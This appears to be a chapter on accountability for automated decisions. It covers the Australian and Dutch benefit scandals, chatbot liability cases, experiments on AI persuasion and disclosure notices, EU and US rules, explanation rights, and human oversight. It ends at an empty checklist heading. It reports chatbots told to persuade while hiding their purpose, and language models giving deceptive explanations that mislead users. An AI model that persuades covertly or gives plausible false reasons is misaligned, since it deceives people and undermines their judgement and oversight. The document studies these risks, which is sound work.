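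The software was simple enough that anyone with a calculator could have repeated the sum, so it was not opaque in Burrell's sense of being too complex to follow. The letters often failed to explain the calculation, but the officials who ran the scheme knew how it worked, and some had read advice that the scheme was illegal. Automation contributed by removing most of the checks that staff had previously made with employers about possible overpayments. Each check had given someone a chance to notice that the average was wrong. The new system instead expected people to find old payslips to disprove the debts.

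### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software that was hard to follow played a part in the Dutch case. The Netherlands pays parents most of the cost of childcare in advance, and the parents pay the rest. For years, if parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A mother with a benefit of €8,000 who could document only €1,800 of her €2,000 share might have to repay all €8,000.

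From 2013 the tax office also used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. The model learned from earlier cases, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received the score without the reasons for it, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee's report on the affair, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament for passing a harsh law, ministers for pressing for action against fraud, the tax office for applying the law without regard to individual circumstances, and the highest administrative court for upholding the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The authorities have since recognised more than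 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. This was collective accountability of the kind Bovens considers suitable for small bodies like cabinets, but it had little effect on Rutte's career. His party won the most seats in the election two months later, and he led the next government too. Individual officials fared no worse, as prosecutors decided the same month not to open a criminal case. Dutch law doesn't allow the prosecution of the central state, as Bovens had noted in 2007. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another.

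Because the model was opaque, officials couldn't see that nationality had raised a family's score, which made discrimination harder to detect. If they had seen this, fewer foreign parents might have faced checks. But people wrote the rule that turned a missing €200 into a debt of €8,000, and it was easy to understand. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, without needing a model, because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud.

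The tax office also had warnings. In 2017 one of its own lawyers wrote a memo saying that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman published a report criticizing its treatment of the same parents. The office kept resisting their claims for about two more years. As in Australia, the larger failure was that people in charge ignored or suppressed what others had already worked out.

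Two scandals can't show that this is typical. They became scandals because investigators could reconstruct what happened, which was possible partly because the decisive rules were simple. If a complex model cost 40,000 families a little money each, the families might never discover that they had anything in common. The cases are therefore good evidence that an institution can escape accountability for years without technical opacity, but weak evidence that technical opacity is harmless.

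### When a chatbot contributed to the choice

In both scandals the state took money from people who had no choice. When a chatbot persuades a user, the user still makes the decision, so the chatbot's owner can also argue in defence that the user chose freely.

Companies have also tried to blame the computer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. When he sued for the difference, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$800. The case was easy because the false statement was on record, Moffatt had relied on it, and his loss was simple to calculate.

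*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a much harder case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, which had ties to the company. The company argued that free-speech law protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

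The ruling required the companies to answer the claims but did not decide whether they were liable. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. A settlement can compensate a family without giving the public an explanation, so by Bovens's definition it provides consequences but leaves out much of the account.

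Causation would have been the hardest question for a jury. Civil courts usually ask whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. Experiments can help only with averages. If a chatbot never prevents the harmful choice in anyone who would otherwise have made it, then:

*share of cases the chatbot caused = (rate with the chatbot − rate without it) ÷ rate with the chatbot*

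Suppose 15% of people make a harmful choice without a chatbot and 20% make it after talking to one. The chatbot then caused a quarter of the harmful choices among people who talked to it (5 ÷ 20). On that evidence alone, every victim's claim would fail, because each has only a 25% chance of being one of the people whose choice the chatbot caused. The chatbot would have to more than double the rate for that chance to pass 50%.

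By the formula, the chatbot instructed to persuade in the book-buying experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro caused 63% of its users' choices of a sponsored book. The chatbot that also had to hide its intention caused only 45%. If buying the book had been harmful, the covert chatbot's owner might, oddly, have escaped liability because deception made the chatbot less effective.

Courts can examine the individual case instead of relying on averages, and chatbots leave better evidence than most persuaders, such as canvassers or friends. A transcript can show that someone opposed an idea on Monday, heard five arguments for it and acted on it on Friday. But it doesn't show what the person would have done without the conversation, or why the model wrote what it did.

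The European Union has eased the second problem for victims. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume it when the victim shows it is likely. The manufacturer, which is best able to make the product less opaque, then has to disprove it.

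None of this would help Amina, because the chatbot changed only her opinion and one submission among 6,000. Even if its developer had slanted the answer on purpose, she couldn't show that a different submission would have saved her benefit. Any harm was to the consultation as a whole, and there is no product liability claim for that. To hold anyone accountable for it, a public body would need the power to examine the chatbot's replies to thousands of residents.

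## Safeguards against undue influence

A court can do little for Amina once the council has voted, so it matters more whether anything could have protected her judgement before then. Lawmakers and developers have tried notices to users, bans on certain techniques, rules for campaigns and limits on what a model may do. The effects of notices have the best evidence, because researchers can randomly decide who sees one.

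### Telling people that it is a machine

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written texts about matters of public interest. The chatbot requirement took effect on 2 August 2026.

Earlier research gave little reason to expect that labelling a message as AI-written would make it less persuasive. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed participants' views.

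A chatbot can reply to people, so a label might matter more in a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the last week of July. Their 1,500 British participants each rated a policy, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. They presented it as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

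A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both labelling the content as AI-generated. The rest saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and the order to hide its purpose. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt its replies to the notice.

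| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. People did notice the real label, since nearly 98% of those who saw only that notice recalled it. The label may have had a small benefit, but probably no more than about 2 points.

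Labels are more informative where people can't tell who is writing, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Even there, a label might not make the arguments less persuasive, because conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when people thought they were talking to a human. But a label would have let forum members refuse to discuss painful subjects with a machine, which is a good reason to require one even if it doesn't reduce persuasion.

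### Telling people what it is for

Quoting the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who read the instructions argued back more, liked the chatbot less and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

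The reduction may be proportionally larger than it appears in the table. No group had a neutral conversation, so the shifts include any drift that would have happened anyway. If that drift was 2 points, the notice cut the true effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60% instead of half.

A rough test for manipulation is whether an influence fades once people learn how it works. About half of this influence persisted. The half that faded wasn't necessarily manipulation, because people who feel suspicious may also dismiss good arguments.

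A legal duty to disclose intent might work less well than disclosure did in the experiment. The card revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose. This is alarming in itself, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the card. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would first delete the one about concealment. An instruction such as "Answer voters' questions with facts and evidence" sounds harmless, but it is close to the most persuasive prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

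Inspectors also can't tell from a chatbot's instructions how it was trained. If a reward model picks the most persuasive of twelve drafts, the chatbot's prompt could contain nothing about persuasion. A useful rule would therefore have to cover the operator's purpose and how the system selects replies, and give inspectors the power to check both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

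People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, as most have with cookie banners. But participants had to exchange at least two messages, whereas a voter who read such a card could close the conversation at once, so the experiment may underestimate how much the notice protects people the first time they see it.

Disclosure also failed in a test by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to what people chose from a bookselling chatbot. Someone choosing a free e-book may see little reason to resist a sales pitch, whereas people have practice at arguing back about politics. This explanation is only a guess, because the notices differed as well as the subjects.

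### A short warning about AI in general

Operators who want to mislead people won't describe their intentions honestly, but a general warning about AI persuasion doesn't depend on their cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that takes less than a minute to read. It explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate".

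The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing and zoning, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, xAI's Grok 4.5 argued about one of fifteen subjects, such as gun purchases or the minimum wage. In both, the chatbot opposed the participant's initial view, or argued a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. This estimate is rough. Warnings reduced the change by an average of 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only a quarter. However, these two averages weight the topics differently, and the average change without a warning is very uncertain. All the methods still indicate a real benefit.

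In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. Their views changed no less than those of people who saw only the general warning, so suspicion may provide most of the protection. But the experiment had only 1,216 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference.

The experiments did not test whether the warning also reduced belief in accurate claims. Orchinik and Rand did measure general trust in generative AI, which fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. That is mildly reassuring, but someone who trusts AI as much as before may still reject a correct statement in a particular conversation.

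Suppose a balanced chatbot and a slanted one each move people by 10 points. If a general warning halves both effects, the two chatbots remain equally influential. If only the slanted chatbot carries a notice, its effect falls to 5 points while the balanced one's stays at 10. A general warning is useful only if it makes people more discerning, or if slanted chatbots are common enough to justify people disregarding some good advice.

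This drawback could be serious where AI corrects false beliefs. If the warning halved the effect of the conversations about conspiracy theories, belief would fall by about 10% instead of 20%. Researchers could test for this by randomly showing the warning before accurate and misleading conversations, then asking people about particular claims from each. Until someone does, there is enough evidence to try the warning in political conversations, but not to display it permanently on every chatbot.

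### What the European Union bans

Notices leave the decision about whom to believe with the user. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act instead bans some forms of influence outright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A practice breaks it only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
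- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The penalty can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission explained how it interprets the conditions in its 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

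Subliminal techniques include images flashed too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The manipulation does not have to be intentional. In the Commission's view, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they improved its ratings. For legal purposes, this largely settles the philosophical dispute over whether software without intentions can manipulate.

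The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took proper precautions. It treats ordinary factual errors by chatbots similarly if the company has warned users and added safeguards, and the system isn't meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

Material distortion means more than a minor influence. Authorities should normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system reaches, but they can look at one person's case if the manipulation was tailored to that person. They can act before any distortion has happened if it is likely.

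The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its seriousness depends partly on how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it is reversible. A companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and likely to harm themselves could break the law, but an engaging app that is unlikely to cause serious harm would not.

### True but selective facts

The landlords' chatbot, which gave Amina forty true facts in favour of the flat payment, shows how narrow the ban is. The first condition is met because the landlords' association is using an AI system. A one-sided list presented as a neutral summary could also count as a deceptive technique, even if every fact in it is true. The European Commission cites consumer cases in which the EU's Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

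If the chatbot announced that it was arguing for the landlords, it would look much more like lawful persuasion, which the Commission places outside the ban. But the Commission says persuaders should explain the system's objectives, provide relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate that information. Presenting forty facts at fifteen seconds each would do little to help people evaluate them, even if the chatbot disclosed whose side it was arguing.

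Amina's submission might satisfy the third condition. In it she supported a change she had opposed, and she would presumably not have done so if she had known what the chatbot left out. A regulator would still have to show that the list appreciably impaired the judgement of an average tenant. An average shift of several points on an attitude scale would be relevant but not conclusive evidence, because good arguments produce such shifts too.

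The case would probably fail on the fourth condition. Amina's loss is serious for a low-income tenant, but it has to result from the distorted behaviour, and neither a regulator nor a court could trace it to her one submission. A regulator could try to treat all the misled tenants as a group, but it would then need evidence that their submissions had changed the result of a five-to-four vote, when the forecast may have mattered more.

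Persuasion through selected true facts would be easier to punish if it sold something ruinous. If a lender's chatbot used forty true facts to talk tenants into loans they couldn't repay, but left out the interest rate, it would be easy to trace the harm to the tenants' decisions and those decisions to the technique. EU consumer law would be easier still to apply, because its ban on misleading business practices doesn't require significant harm. There is no equally convenient law for political persuasion. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to label their political advertisements and name the sponsor, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't govern chatbots.

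Article 5 protects people against disastrous decisions better than against slanted opinions. There is a case for leaving it that way, because regulators who could punish misleading emphasis in political argument would have to decide what a balanced account of housing policy includes, and a government could use that power against its critics. A duty to disclose who is arguing, and for what, avoids most of that danger.

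### Campaign chatbots in the United States

American states have concentrated on fake images and voices. By July 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen cited in *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026). They typically specify when campaigns must disclose their use of AI, and often let candidates sue over advertisements that break the rules. The laws don't deal with chatbots that exchange text messages with voters, since these need no fake images or voices.

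Older laws on bots come closer. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* bans using a bot online to influence a vote, but only if the operator intends to mislead people about whether they are talking to a machine, and does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. A campaign's chatbot that posed as a volunteer called Katie but gave only true information might still be legal. An operator who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under this law, even if the content is false. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records.

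The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) is stricter. Anyone who uses an online bot to seek support for a candidate, party or ballot question must clearly disclose this at the outset. The law does not require proof of intent to deceive. The penalty is $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later one.

Even this law may not cover the way campaigns use chatbots. It defines "online" as appearing on a public website or in a computer or mobile application, and doesn't mention text messages. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. A campaign might argue that a human began the conversation, but a court could answer that the voter's interaction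 with the bot began with the bot's first reply. The question already matters in practice, since one texting company, Convos, had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and with roughly fifty by July 2026.

Newer state laws mostly address a different danger. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes laws in Oregon and Washington that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to follow safety rules for children. Oregon's law takes effect in January 2027 and also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation.

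None of these bot and companion laws requires an operator to disclose the chatbot's instructions, the only disclosure that reduced persuasion in the British experiment. A further notice may add little to a text from a named candidate, because its aim is already fairly obvious. But the British participants also knew a campaign was behind the chatbot, and seeing its instructions still made a large difference.

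### Developers' own thresholds

Developers can act before a campaign gets access to a model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the list. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

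DeepMind tests models for manipulation with experiments on people. In 2026 its researchers described studies in which about 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, money or health. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the tactics didn't consistently predict their success, so counting threats and false claims in transcripts can't replace measuring the effect on people. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a model that seems safe on health may not be safe on public policy.

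The threshold is high enough that a model could beat every debater in the 2026 experiments and remain below it, because moving strangers by 13 points on a policy question falls far short of severe harm. Such a threshold suits a policy about extreme risks, but it gives little protection against a slight slant that reaches millions of people.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework has a similar purpose and had originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also narrowed the framework to severe harms that are measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

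By those criteria the decision is defensible, since persuasion usually works gradually and opponents can reply. But rules for customers work only if the company notices violations. In a July 2026 experiment, an OpenAI model was instructed to argue for sixty British policies in the name of a campaign while hiding its aim, and it shifted people's views by more than 12 points. The experimenters meant no harm, and OpenAI might have caught a real campaign doing the same on a large scale, but the model itself did not prevent this use. A tracked threshold would at least have committed OpenAI to measuring persuasive ability before each major release.

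### Slower and shorter replies

Most of AI's lead over expert debaters disappeared when it had to write slowly and briefly, so a regulator could limit the speed and length of its messages. These limits would be easy to verify, because anyone can count words and seconds without access to the model. They would also be neutral between political opinions, unlike a rule against misleading emphasis.

A limit would remove only roughly a third of a 13-point effect, because the slowed chatbots were still as persuasive as coached debaters, who trailed the ordinary chatbot by about 4 points. The British notice achieved a larger reduction, though the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

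The burden on ordinary users would be much larger. Suppose Amina asks a chatbot to explain her tenancy agreement and a good answer takes 294 words, the average length of the unrestricted replies. If the chatbot were held to the debaters' 54 words per message and 95 seconds per wait, she would need six messages and more than nine minutes to get an answer that a chatbot can normally write in several seconds. The limit would also remove true claims along with false ones, and people need detail to check an argument.

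A narrower rule could apply only to chatbots that operate on behalf of a campaign or advertiser, and let users ask for more text. This would leave tenancy agreements unaffected, but it would miss a general-purpose chatbot with a hidden slant, which already has a larger audience. Campaigns could also get round a limit on each message by sending more messages, so the rule would have to cap the whole conversation. Before adopting such a rule, a government should test the length limit and the delay separately, so that it imposes only what works, and measure how much people learn as well as how much their opinions change.

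Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken any safeguard that depends on the developer. An operator can remove a built-in delay, change the instructions or train away a refusal to campaign. Even a small model becomes considerably more persuasive when a reward model picks its replies, so if the leading companies banned political use, determined campaigns would switch to open models.

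In principle, rules for whoever runs the chatbot avoid this weakness. Article 5 applies to the use of an AI system as well as its sale, and New Jersey's law applies to the person who uses the bot, whichever model it runs on. Offenders are hard to catch, however, because the conversations are private. Inspectors could pose as voters and text campaign chatbots, much as trading-standards officers make test purchases, and the rules could require campaigns to keep transcripts for an auditor. A foreign operator could ignore both measures, but it would still have to find an audience. Companies like OpenAI already have one, and they run their chatbots on their own servers, where a regulator can require access.

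## Explanation, appeal and human oversight

A regulator who can inspect a chatbot protects the public as a whole, but someone who has been refused a loan or lost a benefit needs help with one decision. That person usually asks for the reasons or for a human to review the case, and European law gives some right to both. These rights help little if the reasons only sound convincing or the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes.

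### Whether people have a right to an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have such a right because they need it to protect an important interest. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to put their case to those who decide about them, and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. She calls this informed self-advocacy.
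2. It matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to leave, such as a tax office.
3. Opacity seriously threatens this interest, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

She has in mind explanations about rules. A causal explanation identifies the rule and the facts that produced the result, for example that the applicant's savings were above £6,000. A normative explanation gives the reasons for the rule, for example that the money is meant for people with nothing to fall back on.

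*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming reply to such arguments, holds that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Premises 3 and 4 are the easiest to attack. A tribunal could restore a wrongly refused benefit by hearing the facts again, without anyone learning why the first decision went wrong. But the applicant would still not know what to change before she applied again, so explanations are harder to replace for planning than for correcting mistakes. Some explanations are also harder to give than others. Stating a savings limit is easy, whereas a complex model may not follow any rule short enough to state. An institution that owed people accurate reasons might then have to use a simpler model, even if it made more errors.

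### What European law entitles people to learn

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, she must be able to have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

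*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling usually called the SCHUFA case, shows how a lender and its supplier might both have avoided these duties. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which facts it had used or how much each counted. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, though a lender generally can't explain a score that somebody else calculated.

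The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ruling may also make it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the outcome, because the score may already count as the decision if employees nearly always follow it.

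In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what someone subject to an automated decision can find out about it. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company can't refuse to explain just because its system is complicated. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court,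 which decides how much the person may see.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Court's test is whether she can understand the explanation, so she may have to rely on a regulator or judge to verify it.

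Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it applies even when a person makes the decision, as long as that decision is based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

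Few people can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The rules that classify systems as high-risk in areas such as employment and essential services were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 was not postponed, but it probably has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. The GDPR may also change, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the postponement became law.

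### A refused loan

Suppose Lena, who lives in an EU country, asks her bank for €6,000 to replace her car. The bank's software rejects anyone with a credit score below 65, and an agency has given her 58.

| What Lena wants to know | What she is entitled to |
|---|---|
| Which of her data the agency used | The agency must tell her, and she can have mistakes corrected |
| How those data led to 58 | The agency must explain this in plain terms |
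| The full formula | Probably not, though a regulator or court can demand to see it |
| What part the score played at the bank | The bank must tell her, probably from December 2027 |
| Whether a person can reconsider | Yes, if the refusal was fully automated and an exception allowed it |

The agency tells her that without two late phone bills she would have scored 67. This is useful, especially if she paid the bills on time and can prove it. But she might also have reached 65 if she had lived at her present address for two more years, or if she hadn't asked four other lenders for quotes that month. The agency's explanation is true, but by mentioning only the bills it conceals the factor she might most want to challenge. The landlords' chatbot misled Amina in the same way, using only true facts.

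*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Otherwise, a bank might claim that "low credit score" covers the main elements of its decision.

These rights concern decisions about an individual, but the council changed the rules for every tenant, so none of them is designed for Amina's complaint about the flat payment.

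### Explanations that convince without informing

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, including a wrong one. Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such reasons in *Deceptive explanations by large language models*. People judged news headlines with help from an AI system, which gave either a bare verdict or a verdict with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones did. They were also more effective than bare false verdicts at making people believe false headlines and doubt true ones.

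The deceptive explanations worked less well when their logic was invalid. This gives readers only limited protection, because they can check an explanation's logic as they read but usually can't check its facts. For example, "Your income fell last year, so you are more likely to miss payments" sounds reasonable even if income didn't affect the score.

Honest explanations can also fail to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only these predictions, while the others also read explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

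The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, but this is weaker evidence than the main result.

People can rely on software more without deciding any better. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Caseworkers follow it in 85% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, so on average they get 71.5 cases right. If explanations raise those rates to 90% and 72%, the caseworkers follow the model in about 85 cases instead of 78, but they get 71.4 right.

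Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but the results did not confirm this. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it overblown, but it did slow them down. In the groups given no explanation or a neutral one, 30% and 31% of people beat the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups. This difference could be due to chance. Participants also learned the right answer after every case. A caseworker who never learns what happened to the people she refused may find it harder to notice that good explanations can accompany bad predictions.

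The experiment is about explanations given to the person making a decision, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless to the person affected, who knows her own circumstances and can spot a false claim about them. Lena can check much more easily than a bank employee whether she paid her phone bills late.

### When a person checks the software

Many rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do this job, because they can't reliably tell when to trust the software and when to overrule it. The policies also protect faulty systems from criticism, because an agency can say that a person makes the final decision and blame that person when something goes wrong.

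Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. An imperfect human check is sometimes better than none, but one that catches few errors still costs money and may reassure people who ought to be worried. A council that promises residents that a person checks every decision should know how many errors those checks catch.

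In Anthropic's experiment, professional analysts adopted their AI agent's favoured method 86% of the time, and in the tests of Consult the median check of a response took 19 seconds. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and others on logic questions from a law school entrance test. A language model's answers improved people's accuracy by 10%. But when the researchers made the model right only half the time, people who used it did 4% worse than the model alone.

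Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This would make sense if people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes.

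Review can therefore do harm, because reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 300 wrong. Reviewers look at all of them, correct two-thirds of the errors and mistakenly overturn 2% of the correct decisions:

*errors corrected − errors added = (300 × 2/3) − (9,700 × 0.02) = 200 − 194 = 6*

All that work removes only six errors. Now suppose the reviewers look only at the 1,000 claims the model is least sure about, and these contain 150 of the errors:

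*(150 × 2/3) − (850 × 0.02) = 100 − 17 = 83*

The reviewers do a tenth of the work and remove far more errors. This depends on the model's uncertainty being higher when it is wrong, which someone has to test. Earlier work that Marusich and colleagues cite found that people made better decisions when they saw a model's uncertainty, which gives some support for using it in this way. Selective review still leaves 150 errors untouched, so the people affected would need another way to get them corrected.

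Reviewers are also more useful if they have information the software lacks. A caseworker who has spoken to a tenant may have learned that her rent includes heating, while one who has just the five facts the model used can only second-guess it. Even a well-informed reviewer needs time to investigate and the power to change the result. The Australian assessors could not correct the home-care tool, so their presence was not useful oversight.

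### Appeals and audits without a full explanation

An appeal can correct a decision that nobody can explain. If a tenant says she can't afford her rent, a tribunal can read her bank statements and decide for itself, without knowing why a model classified her as able to pay. The tribunal must look at the facts afresh, because rerunning the model on the same data will usually give the same answer.

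Appeals can be slow, however. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to properly explain its assessment of a customer who was refused a phone contract. The ruling was final, but in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union was still deciding what the company had to tell her.

Appeals also reveal only the errors that people complain about. If a model wrongly refuses 300 people and one in ten appeals successfully, 270 remain without help. After a successful appeal, an agency should therefore look for other people affected by the same mistake. It should also check a random sample of decisions, including those nobody disputed. If 3% of decisions are wrong and checkers recognise every error they see, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Estimating the error rate accurately requires a larger sample.

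An independent tester can learn a lot about a model without understanding how it works. She can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and see whether the score differs. This test might have revealed the role of nationality in the Dutch benefits model. It would miss a model that infers nationality from other facts, such as an address, so she should also compare error rates between groups of real applicants. These tests don't explain why a particular applicant was refused, but the results of either one can provide grounds for suspending the model.

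All of this depends on records. Unless the agency keeps the data it entered, the version of the model and the result, nobody can later repeat the decision, let alone test a change to it. Records also show who did what, but they don't determine who is accountable for the decision. An organisation has to name that person in advance, as Thompson recommends, and give them the power to stop the system.

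### A worked checklist

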